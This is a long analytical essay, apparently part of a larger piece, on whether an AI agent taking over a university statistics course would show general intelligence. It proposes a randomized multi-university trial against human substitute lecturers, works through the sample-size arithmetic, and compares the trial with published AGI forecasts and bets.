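Help from students is harder to measure. If the agent gives a muddled explanation, students may reread the textbook or ask a friend, and their exam results will make the teaching look better than it was. With 40 able students, even a poor system might pass. Comparing the agent with a human substitute does not solve this, because able students would make the substitute look good too.

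### Whether behaviour can establish intelligence

A deeper objection is that no performance, however varied, can establish intelligence. It arose in a dispute over *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a Nature commentary by four academics in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence, commonly and informally defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. People cannot look inside each other's heads, so they infer intelligence from what others say and do, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

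Chen and colleagues think no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers. By their reasoning, passing the course would be one more piece of evidence for a conclusion they already accept.

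In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the definition of general intelligence discussed there fails. A large enough look-up table, which lists a reply for every possible input, could handle any task done through a keyboard. Nobody would call the table intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot be the criterion.

Such a table could not exist for the statistics course. Suppose each of the 40 students sends the agent one yes-or-no answer a week. Over 15 weeks, the 600 answers could form 2⁶⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰) different histories, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impossibly large but says its size is irrelevant because he is arguing about the concept of intelligence. He is right that intelligence can't consist in passing a test. But whether a pass is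 evidence of intelligence depends on how likely an unintelligent system is to pass, and a table that cannot exist does not raise that probability.

Maudlin adds that language models prove that much smaller unintelligent systems can produce mostly good output. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) suggests a way to distinguish a table of stored answers from a system that understands a subject. By its definition, a system knows a domain if the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit while the system stays the same size. A table for adding any two whole numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and one for numbers below 1,000 needs a million. The method children learn at school handles both without getting longer. No test can check an unlimited number of cases, but a term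 of unplanned questions is better than a fixed exam at exposing a system that has only stored answers.

Maudlin's argument about background information is stronger. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to be more careful if many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations. Teams of engineers have built AI models to produce humanlike output, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This is a reason to expect a higher pass rate from narrow systems in the worked example, and to keep the course secret and disrupt it. Maudlin goes further, and told another commenter that performance alone could never persuade him.

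People already give less weight to a perfect exam script when the student might have had help. *Evaluating Intelligence* (Pesce, 2026) describes a mathematical economics class at Brown University that averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48 on a final exam held in person. Pesce attributes the difference to AI use, though the final may have been harder. He also concludes that AI must have general intelligence because testing it has become as hard as testing humans. That difficulty is weak evidence of general intelligence, since many things are hard to measure for similar reasons.

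In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising token prediction. Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need to infer intelligence.

This argument seems to prove too much, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Knowing how a model learned also doesn't tell us what it learned. Johnson reports that Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

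Different mechanisms matter if they lead to different behaviour later. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, recall an experiment from 1964 in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen. The pigeons' success did not mean they could reason about people in other ways. The article also describes a comparison in which language models and humans often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when there was little evidence, humans often withheld judgement, while the models remained confident.

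An agent that tends to act without enough information might mark routine answers as well as a lecturer does, but then accuse a student of copying on poor evidence. Testers would miss this flaw if every case in the term were clear. They could detect it, without settling what intelligence is, by including a few cases in which the right response is to wait or ask for more information.

### Which human is the standard

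Most people could not take over a second-year statistics course on short notice, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that children, average adults and Einstein all have it, at different levels and with different strengths, and they would allow the same variation among machines. They claim that language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do, so a model need not match both the best physicist in physics and the best historian in history.

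Depending on which human the system is compared with, a pass can even be evidence against general intelligence. Suppose "general" means matching an average adult in everything, including knowledge of statistics. Such a system might pass the announced course only 5% of the time, compared with 40% for a narrow system prepared for it. A pass would then lower the probability of generality from 20% to 3%, because preparation would be the better explanation. This case won't arise with real models, which know far more statistics than an average adult, but the course still tests professional knowledge as well as general intelligence. Running a neighbourhood book club for 15 weeks would also take planning, adaptation and improvisation, but it requires no statistics, and an average adult could probably do it.

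Others would set a higher standard. One commenter in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, says the standard could reasonably be the level of the most intelligent humans. Another objects that AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and suggests comparing it with a human who needs the same energy and space. By that standard, an agent that ran the course as well as the substitute but used a thousand times as much energy would not have matched her. This seems a better measure of efficiency than of whether the agent can do the job.

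*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that human intelligence is the only known example of general intelligence, so researchers cannot easily tell which human abilities are essential to it and which are accidents of biology. A qualified colleague is a sensible standard for running a course, but an AI that did not meet that standard might still have as much general intelligence as most people.

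### What would count as a real failure

An agent might also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. It might have no body to teach with in a lecture hall or no legal authority to give grades, or students might refuse to attend.

The online version and a human instructor of record deal with the first two problems, but the students' distrust is harder to classify. Winning over a disappointed class takes social skill, and a human substitute has to do it too. If the students leave before the agent has said anything, though, the result reflects only their distrust, and the testers should discard it.

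Often the testers won't know what caused a failure. Suppose outside problems ruin 30% of terms, whatever kind of system is teaching. In the disrupted course, the pass rate of a general system falls from 70% to 49%, and that of a narrow one from 7% to 4.9%. The general system is still 10 times as likely to pass, so a pass still raises the probability that the system is general to 71%. A failure lowers that probability to about 12%, rather than 7.5%. Outside problems therefore make a failure less informative without weakening the evidence from a pass.

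A lack of information can also be mistaken for a lack of intelligence. In the blog discussion, Brian Leiter, a law professor, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges' written opinions often leave out their real reasons, such as views on economic policy, so the models cannot learn them from the text. Another commenter replies that this seems to be ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Similarly, the agent cannot learn from the course files what the professor never wrote down. If a substitute from another university made the same mistake with the same files, the mistake would be little evidence of how intelligent the agent is.

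Chen and colleagues do not think general intelligence requires a body. They mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story replies that they define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling movement. He thinks they cannot then dismiss requiring such tasks as a human-centred bias. For an online course, the dispute about autonomy matters more.

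### Goals and autonomy

Chen and colleagues accept that current models, unlike humans, do not form independent goals or act unprompted. Even agents that write software usually wait for a user to give them a task. But the researchers say that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and warn against assuming that the two must go together just because humans have both. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

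Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous who says he is not an expert, thinks this answer is much too hasty. In his view, a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue those goals adaptively. He argues that the oracle may be intelligent, but Chen and colleagues need to show that it is *generally* intelligent. He adds that if these requirements are right, language models could not have general intelligence even in principle.

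A contributor to the blog discussion expands on this argument. In an open-ended situation, nobody has specified the task, so a system has to decide what is worth doing. If a person decides each time, the generality belongs to the person. Another contributor replies that reasoning models already set subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end, and that models may lack independent goals partly because companies choose not to provide them, since the results would be unsafe.

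According to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), agency is usually defined as the capacity to act intentionally, and many writers think it comes in degrees. An AI agent's autonomy is its ability to function with little or no human intervention. Autonomy in this sense is easy to achieve, since a set of recorded lectures can play for 15 weeks without intervention. Teaching the course also requires agency sustained over a whole term.

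Suppose the university gives the course to a perfect oracle and a clerk. Every hour, the clerk asks the oracle what to do next and does it. If the course goes well, the oracle has supplied all the judgement, even though it never acted unprompted. This supports Chen and colleagues. But to answer the clerk well in week 8, the oracle must realise that the class needs to return to sampling distributions, although nobody has mentioned them. In doing so, it forms a new goal in response to a new situation, as Conner requires.

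The software around an AI agent already does the clerk's work by prompting the model again after each step, so the two sides may be closer than they seem. The university chooses the overall goal of teaching the course, as it does for human lecturers, and the agent has to work out the smaller goals. The remaining disagreement is whether a system that could answer every question but could not do this for 15 weeks would count as generally intelligent.

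That disagreement affects how strongly a failure would count against general intelligence. Conner might expect a general system to pass the disrupted course 70% of the time, as in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues could reasonably expect a lower rate, perhaps 30%, because they think a system can be general without being good at sustained, self-directed work. Suppose the system initially has a 20% probability of being general, and narrow systems still pass 7% of the time. With the 30% rate, a failure would lower that probability only to 16%, while a pass would raise it to 52%.

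Chen and colleagues would also start with a probability much higher than 20%. If they started at 95%, with the same pass rates, a failure would lower their confidence only to about 93%. They could accept that the agent had lost track of half its promises and still think it had general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would take a failure more seriously. They treat autonomous, goal-directed behaviour as part of the original idea of AGI, and say that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that part of the criticism may already be out of date. A pass with no interventions would be good evidence against the rest.

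The ability to ask for help may be especially revealing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with access to email and files, and rated their autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. They appeared to be at level 2, because they could carry out subtasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. A level 3 agent would recognise this and hand control to a person. For example, a level 2 agent might rule on a complicated plagiarism case by itself, while a level 3 agent would save it for its weekly hour with the head of department. An oracle never has to make that choice, because someone else decides what to ask it.

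### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the question of whether the agent is intelligent and measure how generally and reliably it performs. They separate three assumptions that researchers often combine:

- Generality: a system should do well across a wide range of tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
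- Realism: intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success.

Dhar and colleagues defend only the assumption of generality. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first relies on a fixed set of tasks and trains a robot on handball and badminton, but it fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no one quantity captures what the three sports require. The third trains for performance across all three sports and succeeds without assuming that such a quantity exists. The example is somewhat convenient, since they decide how each robot turns out, but it shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden property called intelligence.

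There is evidence that tests of "intelligence" can be poor guides to usefulness. Models with higher scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two puzzle tests in the ARC-AGI series, did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers.

Their basic measure of generality is a system's expected performance over all the tasks it might face, weighted by how often each occurs. They add that an average can hide important differences. Suppose two agents each complete five of ten tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest. One succeeds at the five easiest, and the other at tasks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A department could trust the first agent with easy work, but it couldn't tell from a task's difficulty whether the second would get it wrong.

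Dhar and colleagues capture this with the spread, S, of an agent's successes along the scale of difficulty, and define generality as 1/S. For separate tasks, S is the square root of the summed squared distances from the average difficulty of the tasks it completed:

> Five easiest tasks: S = √(4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ≈ 3.2, so generality ≈ 0.32
>
> Every other task: S = √(16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) ≈ 6.3, so generality ≈ 0.16

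The more predictable agent scores twice as high. But an agent that completed all ten tasks would score only 0.11, because its successes would cover the whole scale. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing agents with similar overall success. It would suit the course, where the agent and the substitute might make the same number of mistakes, but the substitute might make hers only on the hardest cases.

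On this approach, one course is a small sample. Dhar and colleagues argue from learning theory that using n tasks instead of one can tighten the guarantee about performance on new, related tasks by a factor of about √n, or about four for 16 tasks. The guarantee applies only if the new tasks come from the same range as the old ones, so results from 16 statistics courses would be weak evidence of how well an AI could do bookkeeping.

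The earlier example also works without a verdict on intelligence. Suppose a general system would manage an unannounced bookkeeping job 70% of the time, and a narrow teaching system 5% of the time. Before the course, the agent has an 18% chance of managing the job. A pass in the disrupted course would raise that to 51%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. Maudlin and Chen could accept this forecast even if they disagreed about whether the agent was intelligent. They could check it by giving the agent the bookkeeping job.

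## Running the test and forecasting its result

A single run of the standard case would be weak evidence, because some classes do better than others no matter who teaches them. A more convincing trial would have the agent and human substitutes teach many classes in several fields. Universities could run the trial proposed below with courses they already offer.

### The trial

Several universities would list the courses they teach online in two or more sections. Sections are separate classes, here of about 40 students each, that share a syllabus and final exam. The organisers would randomly draw 38 courses from the list, in fields such as statistics, history, accounting and biology. In each course, a lottery would give one section to the agent and another to a human substitute. Because the two sections share an exam, an unusually hard one would affect both equally.

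The agent and the substitutes would learn on Friday, three days before the first class, which courses they would teach. The other rules of the standard case would apply, including the ban on tuning and the weekly hour with the head of department. The developers would have to supply one version of the agent for the whole term, since an upgrade in week 9 would leave it unclear which version had passed.

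Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, argue that evaluators should measure how a general-purpose system adapts. They complain that most proposed tests, from Turing's onwards, measure performance at a single point in time. A final exam has the same limitation, so the trial should include a short common quiz every three weeks and some planned disruptions:

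- In week 3, the textbook contains a worked example with the wrong answer.
- In week 6, the university cancels all classes, and the teacher has to decide what to drop.
- In week 9, a student disputes a grade with an argument that is half right.
- In week 12, the textbook contains another error like the one in week 3.

Both sections of a course would get the same disruptions in the same week. A teacher who missed the planted error in week 3 but caught the one in week 12 would probably have learned to check the book. If a teacher had not corrected an error after a week, the organisers would correct it so that students didn't take it into the exam. A researcher enrolled as a student could dispute a grade. Outsiders would score the teachers' written replies without being told who wrote them, though they might guess from the style.

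Lecturers from other universities would set the final exam and mark it without seeing students' names or sections, so the agent could not hint at the questions or mark its own students generously. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) took a similar precaution in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, a trial of two ways of teaching physics. One of them wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides, and the instructors never saw the tests.

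### Consent and a lecturer on standby

The physics trial did not need ethics board approval, because it compared normal educational practices over two classes. Deslauriers and colleagues still asked for consent and told students that their test scores would not affect their grades. Only 8 of 157 students opted out or failed to finish.

An AI that runs a course for a whole term and awards grades is not a normal educational practice, so an ethics board would probably want to review the trial. Students should give consent when they register, before the lottery, and should be able to choose a section outside the trial. If they were asked after the lottery, students who dislike AI might leave once they knew they had the agent, and the two groups would then differ before the first class. Telling students early would not give the agent more notice, as long as nobody told its developers which courses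 were on the list.

Each section would also have a lecturer on standby, who could watch classes and read messages. The lecturer would follow written rules on when to step in, for example if the teacher missed a class, leaked private records or ignored a student in distress. Without such rules, a nervous lecturer might step in too early and make the agent look worse than it was. The substitutes' sections would need someone on standby too, since people fall ill.

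The lecturer on standby would log every intervention with the time, the reason and the minutes it took. The trial could score them as follows:

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| The head answers a question in the weekly hour | Not an intervention |
| The standby lecturer corrects a wrong exam date | Minor intervention |
| The standby lecturer teaches a class or re-marks an assignment | Major intervention |
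| The standby lecturer takes over for the rest of the term | The section fails |

The exam results of a section that fails this way need a separate rule. Leaving them out would remove the agent's worst sections from its average, and including them unchanged would credit the agent with the standby lecturer's teaching. A harsh but simple rule is to give the section the lowest section average in the trial, measured in SD. The same rule would apply if a substitute quit.

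### Why student ratings should count for little

Universities usually judge teaching by asking students to rate it, which is cheap and quick. But the evidence that students learn more from highly rated teachers is weak.

*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) combined 97 studies of courses with several sections, different instructors and a common measure of learning. If ratings track learning, the sections with the highest ratings should also have the best results. An influential 1981 review had found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 2017 analysis found 0.23, which fell to about 0.08 to 0.12 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains, so at 0.1, ratings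 would explain 1% of the differences in learning.

Better students may also give higher ratings. In the studies that controlled for students' earlier ability or knowledge, the corrected estimates of the correlation between ratings and learning ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. Most of the 97 studies had ten or fewer sections, and few used random assignment, so the true correlation may not be exactly zero. But it is too weak for ratings to show whether the agent taught as well as a substitute.

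The physics trial suggests one reason. In it, 149 Harvard students each had one class of fluent lecturing and one of active learning, in which they tried problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. Both classes used the same handouts and solutions. Students scored 0.46 SD higher on a test after the active class, but rated how much they felt they had learned 0.56 SD lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning less.

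Students do not always make this mistake. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a similar trial in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active session, perhaps because they were more experienced. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of whole courses, is closer to the physics result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall evaluations rose in every Harvard course his team had changed to active learning.

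The safest conclusion is that ratings can overstate or understate how much students learn. This is a particular problem when testing an AI agent, because language models explain things very fluently. An agent that lectured smoothly might get better ratings than one that made students toss coins and work out the sampling distribution themselves, even if the second class learned more. Ratings should not decide the trial's result, but the trial should still collect them, since complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in exam scores.

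Exam results should count most, together with dropout. Suppose a class of 40 would have averaged 65 marks, but the eight weakest students, who would have averaged 40, leave before the exam. The other 32 average:

> (40 × 65 − 8 × 40) ÷ 32 ≈ 71

The teacher seems to have gained six marks by driving students away. The organisers should therefore try to test everyone who enrolled, including those who left, and report dropout separately.

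Students' performance in the next course is also a useful measure, because an agent might prepare them well for typical exam questions but leave them unable to use statistics in a third-year economics course. Students from both sections would have the same teacher and exams in that course, so the comparison would be fair, but the result would arrive at least a term later.

### How many classes the trial needs

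The trial has to show that the agent's students do not perform much worse than the substitutes' students. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority trial, and they call the largest acceptable shortfall the margin. A margin of 0.2 SD is three marks on an exam with an SD of 15, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. This margin is fairly generous, given that the median effect in the review of education trials mentioned earlier was 0.10 SD.

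The size of the trial also depends on its significance level and power. With a one-sided 5% test, an agent that was 0.2 SD worse than the substitutes would have a 5% chance of passing by luck. The test is one-sided because teaching better than the substitutes would not count as failing. With 80% power, if the agent were exactly as good as the substitutes, the trial would have an 80% chance of showing that it was within the margin.

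On a normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. If every student were independent, each group would need:

> 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 310 students

The 2 at the front allows for uncertainty in both groups' averages.

Students in one class are not independent, because they share a teacher, a timetable and each other. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. Here it is assumed to be 0.1. The number of students then has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

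> 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9

Each group therefore needs 310 × 4.9, or about 1,520 students, which makes 38 sections of 40. The whole trial would have 76 sections and 3,040 students. At 150 hours each, the substitutes would work 5,700 hours.

Deslauriers and colleagues note that many studies of college science courses don't properly account for this clustering. They could analyse students individually in their own trial because each student experienced both kinds of teaching. That isn't possible here, because each student can take the course for the first time only once.

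The number of sections depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Sections per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 38 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.05 | 23 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.2 | 69 |
| Margin of 0.3 SD | 17 |
| Margin of 0.1 SD | 152 |
| 20 students per section | 45 |

If class size is halved, each group needs only seven more sections, because extra students in the same class provide little new information. Comparing sections of the same course and adjusting for students' earlier marks should make the estimates more precise, so the trial might need fewer than 38 sections.

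With 38 sections per group, the agent would pass if its students averaged no more than about one mark below the substitutes' students. This limit is stricter than the three-mark margin because the result has to rule out a true difference of three marks. An agent that was really 1.5 marks worse would be within the margin but would pass only about a third of the time. With one section per group, as in a single run of the standard case, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 12 marks either side of the result, which is wide enough to include almost any plausible difference between the agent and the substitute.

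A pass would mean the agent was about as good as the average of 38 substitutes. Some of those substitutes would be better than the agent, and a department that knew who they were should prefer them.

### A question that forecasters could answer

"When will AI be able to take over a professor's course?" is too vague to forecast, because two people could see the same events and disagree about whether it had happened. A usable version is: "When will an AI agent first pass the course trial?" It would resolve to the date on which a public report shows that all of these conditions hold:

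- The organisers registered the trial in advance and drew the courses at random from at least four fields.
- At least 38 sections per group took part, with about 40 students each.
- The agent got each course no more than three days before the first class, and its developers did not tune it for that course.
- The 90% confidence interval for the difference in exam scores excludes a shortfall of 0.2 SD or more.
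- Dropout was no more than five percentage points higher in the agent's sections.
- Standby lecturers took over no more than two of the agent's sections, and logged no more major interventions per section than for the substitutes.

Three academics with no ties to the developer would settle disputes by majority vote. If no agent passed by the end of 2035, the answer would be "after 2035".

Small changes to these rules could move the date by months or years. One example uses the earlier model of a term as 15 weeks of ten hours' work, in which the agent repairs 90% of its bad weeks. Suppose the question asked only how often the agent finishes a term without a failure it never repairs, and suppose time horizons double every four months, close to the recent pace on software tasks. The model then gives:

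| Courses without a lasting failure | 50% horizon needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | None |
| 80% | 43 hours | 8 months |
| 90% | 96 hours | 12 months |
| 95% | 200 hours | 16 months |

Changing "half of courses" to "95% of courses" delays the forecast date by more than a year. If horizons doubled once a year instead, the delay would be about four years. The model is too crude to predict a date, but the table is useful for estimating the size of the shift.

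The forecast date would be earlier if the question asked when an agent *could* pass, rather than when one has passed. If a company released a good enough agent in January 2028, universities might run the trial that autumn and publish the results in 2029. Adding a condition about results in the next course would delay the answer by another term.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent that is really 0.2 SD worse has a 5% chance of passing one trial. If 20 such agents each had a trial, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The question could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to pass a second trial with new courses.

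### What existing forecasts cover

Most published forecasts are about AGI, which they define in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

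The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The forecast of even odds by 2050 is conditional. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of only 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and that chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

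The panel also had to predict what other panellists would agree on, and that agreement may come later than the event itself. This kind of question is easy to misreport. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after an error about how a similar question was framed.

Passing the course trial is much easier than meeting this definition of AGI. The trial covers one occupation instead of all of them, and the agent has to match an average substitute with a weekend's notice rather than one of the best professors. An agent should therefore pass well before AGI, as the institute defines it, arrives. This isn't certain, because a system could meet the definition while failing at 10% of a professor's tasks, and those might include leading a discussion.

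The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Their median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Models can now reportedly finish about a week's work. If that is right, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the 80% horizon is already between 7 and 10 hours. But these horizons are for software tasks, so the experts could be underestimating progress in software and still be right about everything a professor does.

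A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the "first general AI system". In July 2026, it listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the stronger one. A confident and credible statement from the developers can be enough to resolve the weaker version, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, without a demonstration. If the course question had that rule, a company could settle it with a press release, without its AI teaching any students.

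Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the stronger question, lists a two-hour Turing test among its criteria. Judges use text, images and audio to try to show that the system isn't human. This is much harder than Turing's few minutes of conversation, but two hours is too short to show whether a system keeps its promises for a term. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that met the criteria would not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI, but the market had so few traders that this figure is closer to a few people's opinions than to a forecast.

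A bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has a more varied list of tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
- Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
- Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
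- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write screenplays that could win an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

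If AI can do at least eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be fair. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is now badly out of date.

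Both men agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are much harder than taking over a course, since few professors could win a Nobel Prize. But most of the tasks end in a finished product, such as a book or a proof, and none involves looking after a group of people for months. An AI could therefore win the bet for Brundage and still fail the course trial, or pass the trial without winning him the bet.

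A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that the bet doesn't require the AI to repeat a success, so one lucky legal brief might count. Another reader suggested having the AI do all the work of IT support staff for a month without human help, including planning for updates that go wrong. That test would be closer to the professor scenario than any of the bet's ten tasks.

None of these forecasts is about teaching, but a lecturer could make one for the six duties in the standard case by copying the method of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*. In it, a researcher listed tasks from his own work and estimated when AI would do each to his satisfaction on the first try. He gave AI a 10% chance of being able to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. The chance of managing all six duties could be much lower than the chance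 of managing each one. If an agent had a 90% chance of managing each duty and the chances were independent, it would have a 53% chance of managing all six.

### Capability and adoption

A forecast of when AI can run a course should also be separate from a forecast of when universities will let it. Marcus and Brundage ask their judges whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, so a task can count even if no company has automated it. The course trial similarly measures what the agent can do when a university lets it run a course.

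Adoption depends on more than the trial's result. An agent could pass in 2028 and still be barred from teaching community college courses in California, where state law requires a human instructor. Students might refuse to pay for it, or accreditors might insist on human markers. A college can also replace its instructors with a chatbot even if it teaches badly.

Some definitions mix ability with price. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The equivalent for teaching would be an agent so useful that a department would rather lose its human substitutes than stop using it. This test is practical, but price affects the department's choice. A department might prefer an agent that taught slightly worse than a substitute if the agent cost $300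 a term and the substitute cost $8,000.

Forecasts that use the same label may predict different things. To compare AI forecasters, FutureSearch defined AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admitted that this definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely. The definition covers cost, but it does not cover whether employers are allowed to replace people with machines.

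Forecasters could separately predict when an AI agent will do all six duties in at least 1% of the credit-bearing courses at a country's public universities, with a human only signing the grades. Someone might reasonably give a 60% chance that an agent passes the course trial by 2030 and a 5% chance that adoption reaches 1% by then. If a new law later banned AI instructors, that person should lower the adoption forecast but barely change the forecast for the trial.
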